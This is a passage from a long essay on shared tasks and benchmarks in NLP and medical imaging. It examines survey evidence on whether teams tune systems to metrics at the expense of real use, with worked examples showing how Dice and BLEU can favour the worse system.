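If a false match is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91, and if a missed match is ten times as bad as a false one, the threshold is about 0.09. The same system can serve both users if its probabilities are good. Organisers can check this with a proper scoring rule, a metric that gives a system its best expected score when it reports the probabilities it actually estimates.

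This answers the respondents' objection for many classification tasks, though the system with the best overall score in those tasks may not be the best at a particular user's threshold. The approach is also harder to apply to translation, where a sentence can have many correct translations.

### Research that needs no application

Some researchers would say that a shared task doesn't need an application. A few survey respondents disagreed that a lack of replicability is a problem, on the grounds that shared tasks are meant to inspire research, not to build tools. They were not discussing metrics, but someone accused of ignoring real uses could give the same reply. A parsing competition may teach researchers something about grammar or learning methods even if nobody uses the winning parser.

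Basic research is a good reason not to demand a user for every competition, but it does little to justify doing whatever raises the score. If one team tries hundreds of settings and another tries ten, a reader can't easily tell whether the first team won because of its method or because of the extra tuning. Pedersen argues that a careful analysis of a mediocre system can reveal more about a problem than a list of the settings that produced a high score. The organisers of UniAgent, a shared task proposed for a 2027 conference on language generation, likewise say that the scientific basis of shared tasks lies in the papers that interpret the results. Someone who enters to do basic research therefore has less reason to tune for the last half point than someone who enters to win.

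### The organisers' part

Participants tune to a metric that someone else chose. In the survey, 85% of respondents strongly agreed that organisers should state the metrics clearly when they announce a task. Only six disagreed, none of them strongly. Two of the six explained that it depends on the task, since some tasks exist partly to work out what the metric should be.

A few people who agreed argued that teams need the metric to test their own systems and check the format of their submissions. Other comments warned that releasing the metrics could lead to overfitting. If they meant overfitting to the test set, keeping the metric secret would help much less than hiding the answers and capping uploads. If they meant tuning to the metric, secrecy would make that harder, but teams would probably tune to the field's usual metric instead. They would also not know which errors the organisers considered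 important.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam for language models and assumes that participants will push hard for performance and exploit any ambiguity. The organisers would publish the rankings first, then release the tasks and scoring scripts so that others could check the results. This is a sensible protection against overfitting, but it would not fix a metric that fails to measure what users need.

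Parra Escartín and colleagues ended their article with a checklist for organisers. Its three questions on metrics are whether the organisers state the metrics when they announce the task, whether they state all the metrics that will determine the ranking, and whether they will share the scoring scripts. The checklist has no question about whether the metric represents any use of the system, so a spam-filter competition ranked by F1 could meet all three criteria and still be won by a filter that loses people's mail.

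The omission is surprising, because the same article lists tuning to the metric among the potential problems of shared tasks. It also cites a 2020 critique by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who argued that leaderboards may not measure qualities that matter in practice, such as speed. The omission probably arose because Parra Escartín and colleagues built the checklist from respondents' requests, which were mostly for transparency. They did expect others to modify the checklist over time.

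SemEval's current practice has much the same gap. Its call for 2027 task proposals welcomes both application-oriented tasks and tasks that test the analysis of meaning for its own sake. Reviewers will consider whether the evaluation method is sound, whether the task is hard enough and what impact the data will have on future research. A reviewer could well decide that a metric unrelated to any use is unsound, but organisers don't have to name a use or say which errors would be serious in it. For an application-oriented task, they could do so in a few sentences of the three-page proposal, before any team had started tuning.

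## The 2021 surveys of biomedical image-analysis competitions

Most competitions in medical imaging have an obvious application. Teams build systems that outline tumours in brain scans, find polyps in colonoscopy images or recognise the steps of an operation, and doctors would be the eventual users. Participants who tune to the metric could therefore hardly blame the lack of a known application.

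*Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who had entered competitions at two conferences in 2021, the International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) and the conference on Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI). *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers with the final rankings and adds surveys of organisers and winners. The organisers of all 80 competitions, 30 at ISBI and 50 at MICCAI, agreed to help.

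### Who answered

Participants filled in one form for each system they submitted, answering only the questions that applied to them, up to a maximum of 168. Eisenmann and colleagues received 292 forms and kept 249. They excluded duplicates, forms from people who had not led the development of a system, and the ISBI forms, which they had used to improve the questionnaire. The figures for participants therefore cover only the MICCAI competitions, while the organisers' and winners' answers cover both conferences.

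The 80 competitions belonged to 35 larger events, called challenges. The survey team could write directly to participants in 20 challenges, where the median response rate was 72% (range 11% to 100%). The organisers of the other 15 passed on the survey link, and the response rate for those is unknown.

This is a much better basis than the 2017 survey had, since nobody knows how many people saw that survey's invitation and ignored it. Participants also had reasons to reply that were unrelated to their views on metrics. For example, *Biomedical Challenge Survey*, the invitation for the CholecTriplet2021 challenge, offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to anyone who completed the form carefully, as well as entry into a prize draw. Participants answered before they knew their final rank, so winners couldn't adjust their account of what they had done to fit their success.

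### What participants did with the metric

Deep learning was the basis of 94% of the entries (233 systems). For 71% of these (about 165), the team considered the competition's metrics when searching for hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training a neural network. Unlike the 2017 item, this question was about a single entry and didn't mention the application, so the answers are easier to interpret but are weaker evidence on whether teams neglect the application.

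The 71% of participants who said they took the metrics into account could have done anything from comparing a few versions by the official score to designing the whole search around it. It is perhaps more surprising that 29% did not take the metrics into account, given that they were in a competition. Most searches were small. Teams tried a median of about 10 combinations of settings, although one reported 11 million, and spent a median of 80 working hours on development. Participants estimated that they made a median of 60% of their decisions by judgement and 40% by experiment.

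Two other questions give some idea of how much attention participants gave the application. Before deciding to submit, 15% of respondents had spent much of their effort checking that the competition's design, including its metrics and ranking, was reasonable. Respondents could name only three main activities, and 73% named method development. Someone who spent an afternoon thinking about the metric would probably have left it off the list, so more than 15% may have checked.

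Only 47 of the 210 teams with more than one member (22%) had a domain expert, such as a doctor or biologist. The share is 19% if people who worked alone are included. Of the 47 teams, two thirds involved the expert in exploring the problem or the data, about half in designing the algorithm, and only 9%, or about four teams, in tuning and optimisation. The other teams may have trusted the organisers, some of whom worked in hospital departments, to have chosen a metric that reflected medical needs.

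### Why they took part

Respondents could tick several motives:

| Motive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exchanging knowledge | 70% |
| Comparing their method with others | 65% |
| Access to data | 52% |
| Being part of a publication about the competition | 50% |
| Winning | 42% |
| Networking | 31% |
| Awards or prize money | 16% |

The low figure for prize money is unsurprising, because many competitions offer none. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 tasks from medical-imaging competitions between 2018 and 2023 and found cash prizes in 39% of them, with a median of about €1,800.

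The wish to win can't fully explain tuning in medical imaging, though some respondents to the 2017 survey gave it as their reason. About 165 teams took the metrics into account, but only about 105 respondents gave winning as a motive, so at least 60 used the metrics without naming it. Many of them probably wanted to compare their method with others, which required using the same metrics.

### Whether attention to the metric goes with winning

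Winners were more likely than other participants to name winning as a motive (64% compared with 40%). They also worked longer before deciding to submit, a median of 120 hours compared with 56, and spent 10% of their development time analysing failures, compared with 5%.

To find out what else distinguished winners, Eisenmann and colleagues tested many variables one at a time with a logistic mixed model, which estimates how the odds of winning vary with each variable while allowing for differences between competitions. Eight variables, including attention to the metrics during the hyperparameter search, reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 means that if the variable had nothing to do with winning, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time.

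However, the team had collected more than 100 variables. If someone tests 100 irrelevant variables, about five will pass the threshold by chance, and eight is not many more than five. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 100 tests would require p < 0.0005. After Eisenmann and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, none of the eight variables was significant.

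This doesn't show that attention to the metric made no difference. Only 22 winners had filled in the participants' survey, too few to reveal any but a very large effect. If 150 of 211 other teams (71%) had taken the metrics into account, for example, at least 20 of the 22 winners would have had to do the same for a simple comparison of percentages to reach p < 0.05. At a threshold of 0.0005, even all 22 would not have been enough.

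The team also ran two analyses that considered together several variables chosen by image-analysis experts. When they compared winners with everyone else, only the wish to win had p < 0.05. When they compared the best 30% of entries with the rest, attention to the metrics had p < 0.05. The top 30% is a larger group than the winners, which makes an effect easier to detect. This is moderate evidence that attention to the metric goes with a good rank, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other, because teams that study the scoring rules may be more thorough in general.

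Because the sample had so few winners, Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed winners separately after the results were out and received 38 responses. Several members of the survey team who had won repeatedly wrote a list of strategies for the respondents to rate. The three rated most highly were taking the metrics into account when designing the method, analysing and handling failures, and knowing the state of the art.

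Winners are well placed to know what they did, but they can be wrong about which parts of it mattered. Nobody asked losing teams the same questions, and they might have given the same advice. Most winners also recommended having a biologist or clinician on the team, which may well improve a system, although most of them had won without one.

### What the organisers thought of the results

Organisers sent in 54 responses. They judged that 43% of the winning algorithms had beaten the previous state of the art. They saw substantial progress in 47% of competitions and minor progress in 32%, but considered the underlying problem solved in only 11%.

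In a competition on kidneys and kidney tumours, for example, the organisers reported substantial progress but said that small cysts and tumours remained difficult. In a surgical video competition, the systems could reliably recognise only one of four actions, "hold".

These are organisers' opinions of their own competitions, and some may have overstated the progress. They presumably also used the competition's metrics to decide whether a system had beaten the state of the art. If so, the 43% isn't independent evidence that the winning systems were more useful to doctors.

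Some organisers reported that their metrics had failed to reflect medical needs, and that pixel-level results had sometimes improved substantially while results for whole lesions or cases had not improved much. In medicine, the results for whole lesions or cases usually matter more. Some organisers also found that many systems' scores differed only in the fourth decimal place, so a team could have gained several ranks through a change that no doctor would notice.

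### How an overlap score can hide a missed lesion

Many competitions ask systems to mark every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, that belongs to a tumour or other lesion. The usual metric is the Dice score, which measures how far the system's marking overlaps with a reference marking by experts:

Dice = 2 × correctly marked voxels ÷ (voxels marked by the system + voxels in the reference).

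The Dice coefficient ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and it is the F1 formula applied to voxels.

Suppose a brain scan shows a large lesion of 1,000 voxels and a small one of 20. System A outlines the large lesion well but misses the small one, while System B finds both but outlines the large one less precisely.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct voxels in the large lesion | 950 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
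| Correct voxels in the small lesion | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Healthy voxels marked by mistake | 50 | 105 |
| Dice | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| Lesions found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

System A clearly wins on Dice. If it had also marked every voxel of the small lesion correctly, its score would only have risen from 0.941 to 0.951, so a team tuning to Dice would gain more by improving the outline of the large lesion.

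A may be the better system for a surgeon planning to remove the large lesion, but B is much better for a doctor checking whether a cancer has spread, because the small lesion may be the new one. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, where a system that finds one of three structures gets a higher Dice score than a system that finds all three. They warn that in cancer monitoring, missing an increase in the number of lesions can have serious consequences for the patient.

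The imbalance can be far greater in real scans. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) describes a lesion that was one of 59 in a patient's scan but made up only 0.07% of the diseased voxels. The same imbalance can affect training, because if every voxel counts equally in the loss, missing a tiny lesion barely increases the loss. In the 2021 survey, where participants could choose more than one answer, 26% trained their networks with a loss based on Dice, and 32% with one that combined Dice and another common loss.

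One remedy is to compute Dice for each lesion separately. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) gives the formula that BraTS, a long-running series of brain-tumour competitions, used in 2023. Apart from some preparatory steps, it is:

lesion-wise Dice = sum of the Dice scores of the lesions found ÷ (lesions found + lesions missed + false lesions).

System A scores 0.95 on the large lesion and 0 on the small one, for an average of 0.95 ÷ 2 = 0.475. System B scores 0.90 and 0.75, for an average of 1.65 ÷ 2 = 0.825. The ranking reverses, and a team tuning to this metric would have good reason to look for small lesions.

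### Whether teams neglected the medical problem

Eisenmann and colleagues write that the winners' advice to build the metrics into the method implies a focus largely on "overfitting to the current metrics rather than solving the underlying domain problem".

The conclusion about "overfitting" seems to refer to systems that do well on the official metric, even on new scans, without being much use to a doctor. The word is confusing here because the surveys didn't measure overfitting to the test set. Organisers reported cheating in 4% of cases, when people used several accounts to submit similar methods or tried to extract the test set.

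The surveys give only weak support for the claim that participants tune their systems to the metric rather than to real applications. Like the 2017 survey, they didn't ask whether participants had ever had to choose between a better score and a more useful system. If the metric were lesion-wise Dice and doctors needed to find every lesion, improving the score would also make the system more useful. The winners also gave one of their highest ratings to analysing failures, which probably involved looking at scans that the system had got wrong. That could help patients as well as the score.

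The small number of solved problems also does not show that teams were pursuing the wrong goal. Organisers mainly attributed the remaining failures to poor imaging conditions such as blur (27%), difficulty in generalising to new data (23%) and poor performance on particular categories (19%). The data may be another obstacle. Reinke and colleagues reviewed 458 tasks and found that the median task used scans from a single medical centre. A system trained on such data could fail at another hospital even if the metric were ideal.

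Competition work can also lead to clinical products. Reinke and colleagues mention MammoScreen, which began as an entry in a mammography competition and which the United States Food and Drug Administration later cleared for clinical use. They also say few medical-imaging algorithms have got that far.

There is better support for a more modest claim, that many teams relied on a metric without knowing whether it suited the application, and so could neglect doctors' needs unintentionally. Few involved an expert in tuning, and few prioritised checking the competition's design. Organisers had not always thought hard about the metric either. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022 why they had chosen their metrics, and in 24% of cases the reason was that the metrics were common practice.

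The effect of tuning on usefulness is easier to see in a single entry than in a survey. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing*, describe a system for the 2026 BraTS competition on brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. They openly tuned a series of clean-up rules to lesion-wise Dice. Among other corrections, one set of rules deleted very small patches that the network had marked, because many of them were false alarms.

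Liu and Wang tested the rules on 1,296 training scans, processing each scan with a network that had not been trained on it. The rules raised average lesion-wise Dice from 0.555 to 0.619 and reduced a standard measure of error in the outlines from 111 to 84 millimetres, so they improved more than the target metric. But the F1 score for small lesions fell from 0.360 to 0.277 for the part of the tumour that shows up with contrast dye. Liu and Wang describe this drop as intended and consider the other gains worth it. Someone planning treatment for large tumours might accept that trade-off more readily than someone looking for early signs of spread.

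The same entry contains a separate example of overfitting. Another rule deleted marked areas that lay partly outside the brain and appeared to improve the leaderboard score. On the 1,296 training scans, the rule affected only six cases and made the average very slightly worse. Liu and Wang attribute the leaderboard gain to a single deletion and advise others to leave the rule out, although their submitted system included it.

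### Metrics Reloaded

Eisenmann and colleagues asked organisers to make sure that their competitions reflect real medical needs, and pointed to an existing project with this aim. In that project, *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for choosing metrics with a group of 73 experts. The two teams overlap, so the project is partly the survey team's own response to the problem.

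The procedure begins with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the system's purpose and its data. The user has to say, for example, whether exact boundaries matter, whether the structures are small, whether some errors are worse than others and how reliable the experts' markings are. A system for planning radiotherapy needs exact outlines, whereas one for tracking cells may only need to locate their centres. Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that the same kind of network could do both jobs but should be evaluated with different metrics.

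The fingerprint also determines which of four kinds of problem the user has:

- classifying a whole image
- detecting objects
- marking all the pixels of a given type
- marking each object separately

This step would help with the two systems in the Dice example. If the purpose is to find every lesion, the task is detection, and the organiser should count the lesions that a system finds, misses and falsely reports. Maier-Hein and colleagues treat finding multiple sclerosis lesions as a detection problem. They treat outlining the liver, a single large organ, as a pixel-marking problem, for which Dice is a reasonable choice.

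Even then, they advise against using Dice alone, because it largely ignores shape. They generally recommend adding a boundary metric, by default the normalised surface distance, which measures how much of the outline lies within a tolerated distance of the reference. When some classification errors are worse than others, they recommend expected cost, which Ferrer and colleagues also favour.

Developers sometimes choose Dice as the metric because they trained the network with a Dice loss. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend reversing this order, by choosing the metric to suit the medical purpose and then letting it guide the choice of loss. Developers who do this are still tuning to the metric, but the tuning should help the user.

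The group reached its recommendations through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questionnaires until they largely agree. Each part of the procedure needed more than 75% agreement, and no more than 7% disagreed with any part. The group also worked through a range of biological and medical examples. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for proving one set of metrics better than another. They have good evidence that experts find the procedure sensible, but no evidence that competitions using it produce systems that help more patients.

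The result also depends on who fills in the fingerprint. An organiser who doesn't know that doctors need to find the smallest lesions will describe the problem wrongly, and the procedure will then lead to the wrong metric.

### Competitions in 2025 and 2026

Several recent competitions use metrics that fit these recommendations, although it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to Metrics Reloaded. FOMO25, a competition for general-purpose brain-scan models, paired Dice with normalised surface distance in one task. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports that the organisers followed published recommendations but found no standard ones for another task, where they measured average error and correlation. Metrics Reloaded covers only problems where the answer is a category.

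*TriALS* (2026) describes a competition on liver lesions whose organisers ranked teams separately on up to 11 metrics and averaged the ranks, partly to discourage teams from optimising a single metric. Four of the 11 measure whether a system finds the lesions. However, the list includes both Dice and volumetric overlap error, which express the same overlap in two ways for any one scan. Reinke and colleagues advise against combining such closely related metrics because the second adds no information. Including both in the average also gives overlap extra weight.

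SynthRAD2025, in which teams generated artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy, came closer to measuring the application itself. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2026) explains that six of the 11 metrics compared the radiation doses calculated for the patient, three with photon beams and three with proton beams. The organisers also limited processing to 15 minutes per scan. Teams could still tune to these metrics, but they would find it hard to score well with scans that gave the wrong dose.

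Older habits persist in published research. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tabulated the metrics in papers on multiple sclerosis lesions from 1996 to 2025 and found that Dice was dominant. Many papers also reported how many lesions a system found, but few measured how well it outlined each one. Basit and colleagues use a problem fingerprint to argue for reporting both, with separate results for small, medium and large lesions.

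Even a better ranking metric may not reflect how well a system handles small lesions. The 2026 competition on brain metastases ranks systems by lesion-wise Dice, according to Liu and Wang, and its scoring program separately reports an F1 score for small lesions. The organisers define these as lesions under 27 cubic millimetres, the volume of a cube 3 millimetres wide. Islam and Tabassum (2026), in *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1*, compared several networks on both measures. For the part of the tumour that shows up with contrast dye, the network Primus beat ResEncL on lesion-wise Dice, by 0.710 to 0.693. On small lesions, Primus had an F1 score of 0.052, against 0.452 for ResEncL.

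Islam and Tabassum suspect that Primus misses small lesions because it processes a scan in blocks about as large as the lesions. They averaged the two networks' predictions to combine their strengths. The combined system scored 0.711 on lesion-wise Dice but only 0.064 on small lesions, because Primus often gave these lesions such a low probability that the average fell below the threshold for marking them.

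## What other surveys of researchers say about benchmarks

Other researchers have asked people in language technology what they think of benchmarks in general. A benchmark is a data set and a metric that anyone can use to test a system. Shared tasks often produce benchmarks that remain available after the task ends, but researchers also report benchmark scores in ordinary papers, where there is no deadline and the answers are often public.

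Most of the questions in these surveys are about the field as a whole or the quality of its metrics, so the answers can't show how many people tune their own systems to a metric. Someone who complains that researchers in the field chase scores may or may not do so themselves.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report the largest of these surveys, the NLP Community Metasurvey, which they ran in May and June 2022. They targeted active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the main computational-linguistics venues in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, about 5% of all active researchers, and the published results cover only those 327.

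Respondents read opinionated statements and chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". Every point on the scale had a label, unlike in the 2017 survey. Respondents could instead say that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to answer, and the percentages exclude these answers. At the end of each section, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues took the idea of asking for predictions from a survey of philosophers, whose designers suspected that a field's received wisdom sometimes rests on mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think.

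In the survey, 88% of respondents agreed at least weakly with the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks". The only statement that drew more agreement (89%) was that NLP research has so far been good for the world. Only 36% agreed that text-only benchmarks could, in principle, show how well a model understands language.

The 327 respondents were not a random sample, so the error in the 88% could be larger than the roughly 3.5 points either way expected from chance alone. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Critics of benchmarks may also have been more likely to reply, but the true share would be below half only if they were more than seven times as likely to reply as everyone else. For the 66% in the 2017 survey, they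 would need to be only about twice as likely.

The majority is therefore probably real, but it is less clear what those respondents were agreeing to. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between a belief and a signal of where a person stands relative to received wisdom. People can also easily agree with a criticism of "the field" because they can take it to mean everybody else. The 2017 item, on which 66% leaned towards yes, by contrast asked people about their own habits.

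The words "too much" in the 2022 item are another difference between the surveys. A participant who tunes every entry to the metric and sees nothing wrong with it would have ticked "Always" in 2017 and "disagree" in 2022. Someone who never enters competitions but is tired of reviewing papers about half-point gains would have agreed in 2022 and couldn't have answered the 2017 item. The two results are compatible, since people who see a lot of tuning might well think there is too much of it, but the 2022 result doesn't confirm the 2017 one.

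### What researchers think their colleagues believe

On average, respondents predicted that 65% of their colleagues would agree that the field focuses too much on benchmarks and that about a third would reject this criticism, but only 12% rejected it. They also predicted that 47% would agree that text-only benchmarks can measure understanding, but 36% did. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community "greatly overestimates its own belief in the usefulness of benchmarks". This goes slightly beyond the first result, because a person can find benchmarks useful and still think that researchers spend too much effort on them.

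Part of the mismatch probably has nothing to do with benchmarks. As Michael and colleagues point out, people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, and both predictions were too close to 50%. The averaging method adds to the effect because it treats each range as its midpoint. A guess of 80–100% counts as 90%, so the average could have reached 88% only if about nine in ten respondents had chosen the top range.

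Five statements in the survey drew more than 80% agreement, and respondents underestimated the agreement with all five, by between 16 and 29 points. The 23-point gap for benchmarks is in the middle of that range, so it is about the size to expect. Even if respondents were guessing cautiously, most evidently didn't know how many of their colleagues shared the complaint.

Such a mistake could affect what people build. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because the community doesn't seem to value it and reviewers would probably reject the paper. For similar reasons, a team with two versions of a system could write up the higher-scoring one, although it thinks the other would be more useful.

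To see how much the mistake might matter, suppose a conference sends a paper to three reviewers picked at random from the field. A researcher who believes that 65% of the field is not content with the current focus on benchmarks would expect a 73% chance that at least one reviewer is content with it (1 − 0.65³). With the true figure of 88%, the chance is 32% (1 − 0.88³).

This is only a hypothesis, because the survey didn't ask whether respondents acted on their predictions. Reviewers may also not act on their opinions. A reviewer who thinks the field is too concerned with scores may still reject a paper with a low score, because scores are easier to compare than usefulness.

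In a shared task, the official ranking doesn't depend on what colleagues think of the metric. A team that learned about the 88% would have a better reason to write an unusual paper, but it would still need a high score to win.

### Clear tasks with doubtful metrics

People who think the field optimises too much for benchmarks could be objecting to the tasks, the data or the metrics, and the Metasurvey didn't separate these. Respondents did show some sign of dissatisfaction with the tasks. Asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose problem formulation and task design, the most popular answer. Only 12% had predicted that it would be the most popular.

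Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, surveyed 46 practitioners recruited through social media, mailing lists and a technology company. Of these, 32 described themselves as academic researchers. Respondents rated the definition and the metrics of eight common language tasks on separate scales from 1 to 6, skipping any tasks they didn't know. For the definition, 6 meant that the whole community understands the task's objective in the same way, and 1 meant that the objective differs from person to person. For the metrics, 6 meant that the usual ones capture everything about performance that they should and nothing else.

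Thirty-four people rated machine translation, and the same number rated named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They considered both tasks well defined, with average scores of 5.26 for translation and 5.18 for named-entity recognition, but they rated the metrics for translation lower, at 3.76 compared with 4.71.

Subramonian and colleagues attribute the low rating to automatic metrics such as BLEU, which often rank translations differently than people do. Names are easier to score because a system has usually either found the name or missed it.

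Respondents rated translation as the best defined of the eight tasks but its metrics as among the three worst, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the metric defines the task. The results give more support to the argument that some tasks are too vague to have a clear application. Natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, had the lowest score for definition, 3.93, and its metrics scored only 3.60. A participant in an inference competition could reasonably say that neither the metric nor the objective gave much guidance about real use.

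The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so respondents thought the translation metrics were middling rather than bad. The seven who considered themselves experts in translation rated them higher (4.29) than the 27 with only a passing knowledge (3.63). The experts may have had better metrics than BLEU in mind, or they may have grown used to the ones they work with, but seven people are too few to tell.

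The question was also about performance on the task, which may differ from usefulness in an application. A metric could match human judgments of translation perfectly and still not measure speed or cost. As in the Metasurvey, respondents did not have to say how they tuned their own systems.

### Whether people who choose models trust the scores

Interviews from the last few years suggest that the people who choose systems use benchmark scores, but cautiously. Tuning to a metric could therefore harm their users.

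*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024, including academic and industrial researchers, policy analysts and people who work on products. All of them had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. They were generally comfortable using scores to compare models. The academics mostly thought public benchmarks were suitable for measuring research progress, but those in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions, even when their own organisation had developed the benchmark for a specific purpose. They complained of unclear goals and of tests that didn't resemble actual use.

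Hardy and colleagues also found that scores led companies to reject models more often than to adopt them. A high score didn't guarantee deployment, and product teams made further checks, sometimes with their own tests. These checks give users some protection, because someone may notice before release that a system doesn't work as well as it scores.

It does not help in the opposite case, when a mediocre score keeps a useful system out of the second round. For example, a company that considered only parsers with an attachment score above 90% would have rejected the fastest one in the film-review experiment.

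Researchers who use language models as tools may pay even less attention to rankings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Seven of the eight chose models mainly because people they knew recommended them, and one estimated that 90% of choices were made this way. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. The participants preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests.

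Sadeghi and colleagues describe a near-universal paradox in which researchers distrust leaderboards but still use them as a rough guide. Their interviews support this for only some participants. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about language-model leaderboards before the interview, and one said they had never checked a ranking. The interviewer showed everyone a short overview of the main types of leaderboard, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression.

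The differences between fields are more relevant to tuning. The NLP researchers reported pressure to compare their work with the best published results, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three people in NLP and two from each of the others, but it fits the idea that people attend to a score because their field expects it, whatever they privately think of it.

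Evaluation can be hard even when developers know what their product is for. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models, in areas such as healthcare, legal services and education. They have to judge qualities that depend on the context and are often hard to define, so they may struggle to say what counts as a good answer.

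### No repeat of the 2017 question

No later survey appears to have asked the 2017 question in a comparable form. The 2021 survey of medical-imaging competitions came nearest, but its question about metrics didn't mention the application. The 66% is therefore still a single measurement, and nobody knows whether the share has changed since.

Organisers could easily find out more, since some already send their participants a questionnaire. GermEval (2025), a series of shared tasks on German text, had one with 34 questions. Nine teams answered it in June and July 2025, after entering a competition to detect "candy speech" (friendly and supportive comments) on YouTube. Students had done most of the work in six of the teams.

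The organisers asked about team members, training data, models, hardware and what to change next time. They didn't ask whether teams had tuned to the metric or thought about a use for the system. The closest question was what teams had focused on when building their systems. Four of the nine chose tuning a classifier's settings. The organisers didn't specify what the tuning was for, but most teams probably assumed it was for the score.

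The free comments are more informative. Three teams wanted more feedback from scores during development. One asked for a live leaderboard because it couldn't tell how well it was doing, and another wanted to see its rivals' scores to increase "the competitive spirit". A fourth team said the official metric for one subtask didn't seem to correlate with the F1 score it had been using. That team had evidently tracked a metric other than the official one, though F1 isn't necessarily closer to any application.

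Some teams thought about how systems would work on other data. Four ticked a box asking for less biased sampling of the comments, and three wanted the task to cover several domains. One team worried that a system trained on these comments would do worse on other people's, because many came from fans of a few YouTubers and those fans might have their own way of talking.

GermEval also asked each team for the identifier it had used in its submission. Organisers could therefore compare a team's answers with its output, which was impossible in the anonymous 2017 survey. They could also ask whether a team had held back a version it thought more useful, request that version, and have people judge both. Teams might be less frank when they can be identified, but organisers would have evidence besides their answers.

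## Machine translation: systems tuned to a metric and judged by people

At WMT, human judgments of the translations determine the official ranking. Teams still rely on automatic metrics during development because they need a score after every change and can't keep asking human judges.

Human judging at WMT complicates one of the reasons participants gave in the 2017 survey, that they had to tune to the metric to win. Up to 46% of the survey's participants had entered WMT, where an automatic metric is only a substitute for the judges. A team that tunes to a misleading metric can lose places in the ranking as well as build a less useful system.

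### How BLEU can prefer the worse translation

For many years the usual substitute was BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a system's translation with a reference translation by a person and counts the word sequences they share:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the system's translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word or sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, a penalty for short translations, equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the translation's.

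Suppose the reference is "patients with heart problems must not take these tablets", and two systems translate the same sentence:

- System A: "patients with heart problems must take these tablets"
- System B: "patients with heart problems should avoid these tablets"

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
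| Three-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Penalty for length | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| BLEU | 0.610 | 0.363 |

System A leaves out "not" and tells heart patients to take the tablets, yet it easily outscores System B, which gives the right advice in different words. The missing "not" lowers System A's score very little, while the different wording lowers System B's score a lot.

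Developers normally pool BLEU's counts of matching words and phrases over thousands of sentences, so a single missing "not" or a single good paraphrase has little effect on the total. Over a whole test set, output that shares more words with a good human translation is usually better. But a team that tunes to BLEU raises its score more by matching a translator's likely wording than by protecting the small words that reverse a sentence's meaning.

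### The tuning tasks of 2011 to 2016

The statistical systems of that period scored each candidate translation on several criteria, such as fluency, length and word choice. They multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results and chose the candidate with the highest total. Tuning adjusted these weights.

By 2011, several metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did, but most developers still tuned to BLEU. WMT's *Invitation-only Task* (2011) was designed to test whether tuning to a better metric would produce better translations. The organisers gave metric designers the same translation system, development data and tuning program. Each designer plugged in a metric and sent back the resulting weights and translations. People hired online would then compare the translations with each other and with those from a version of the system tuned to BLEU.

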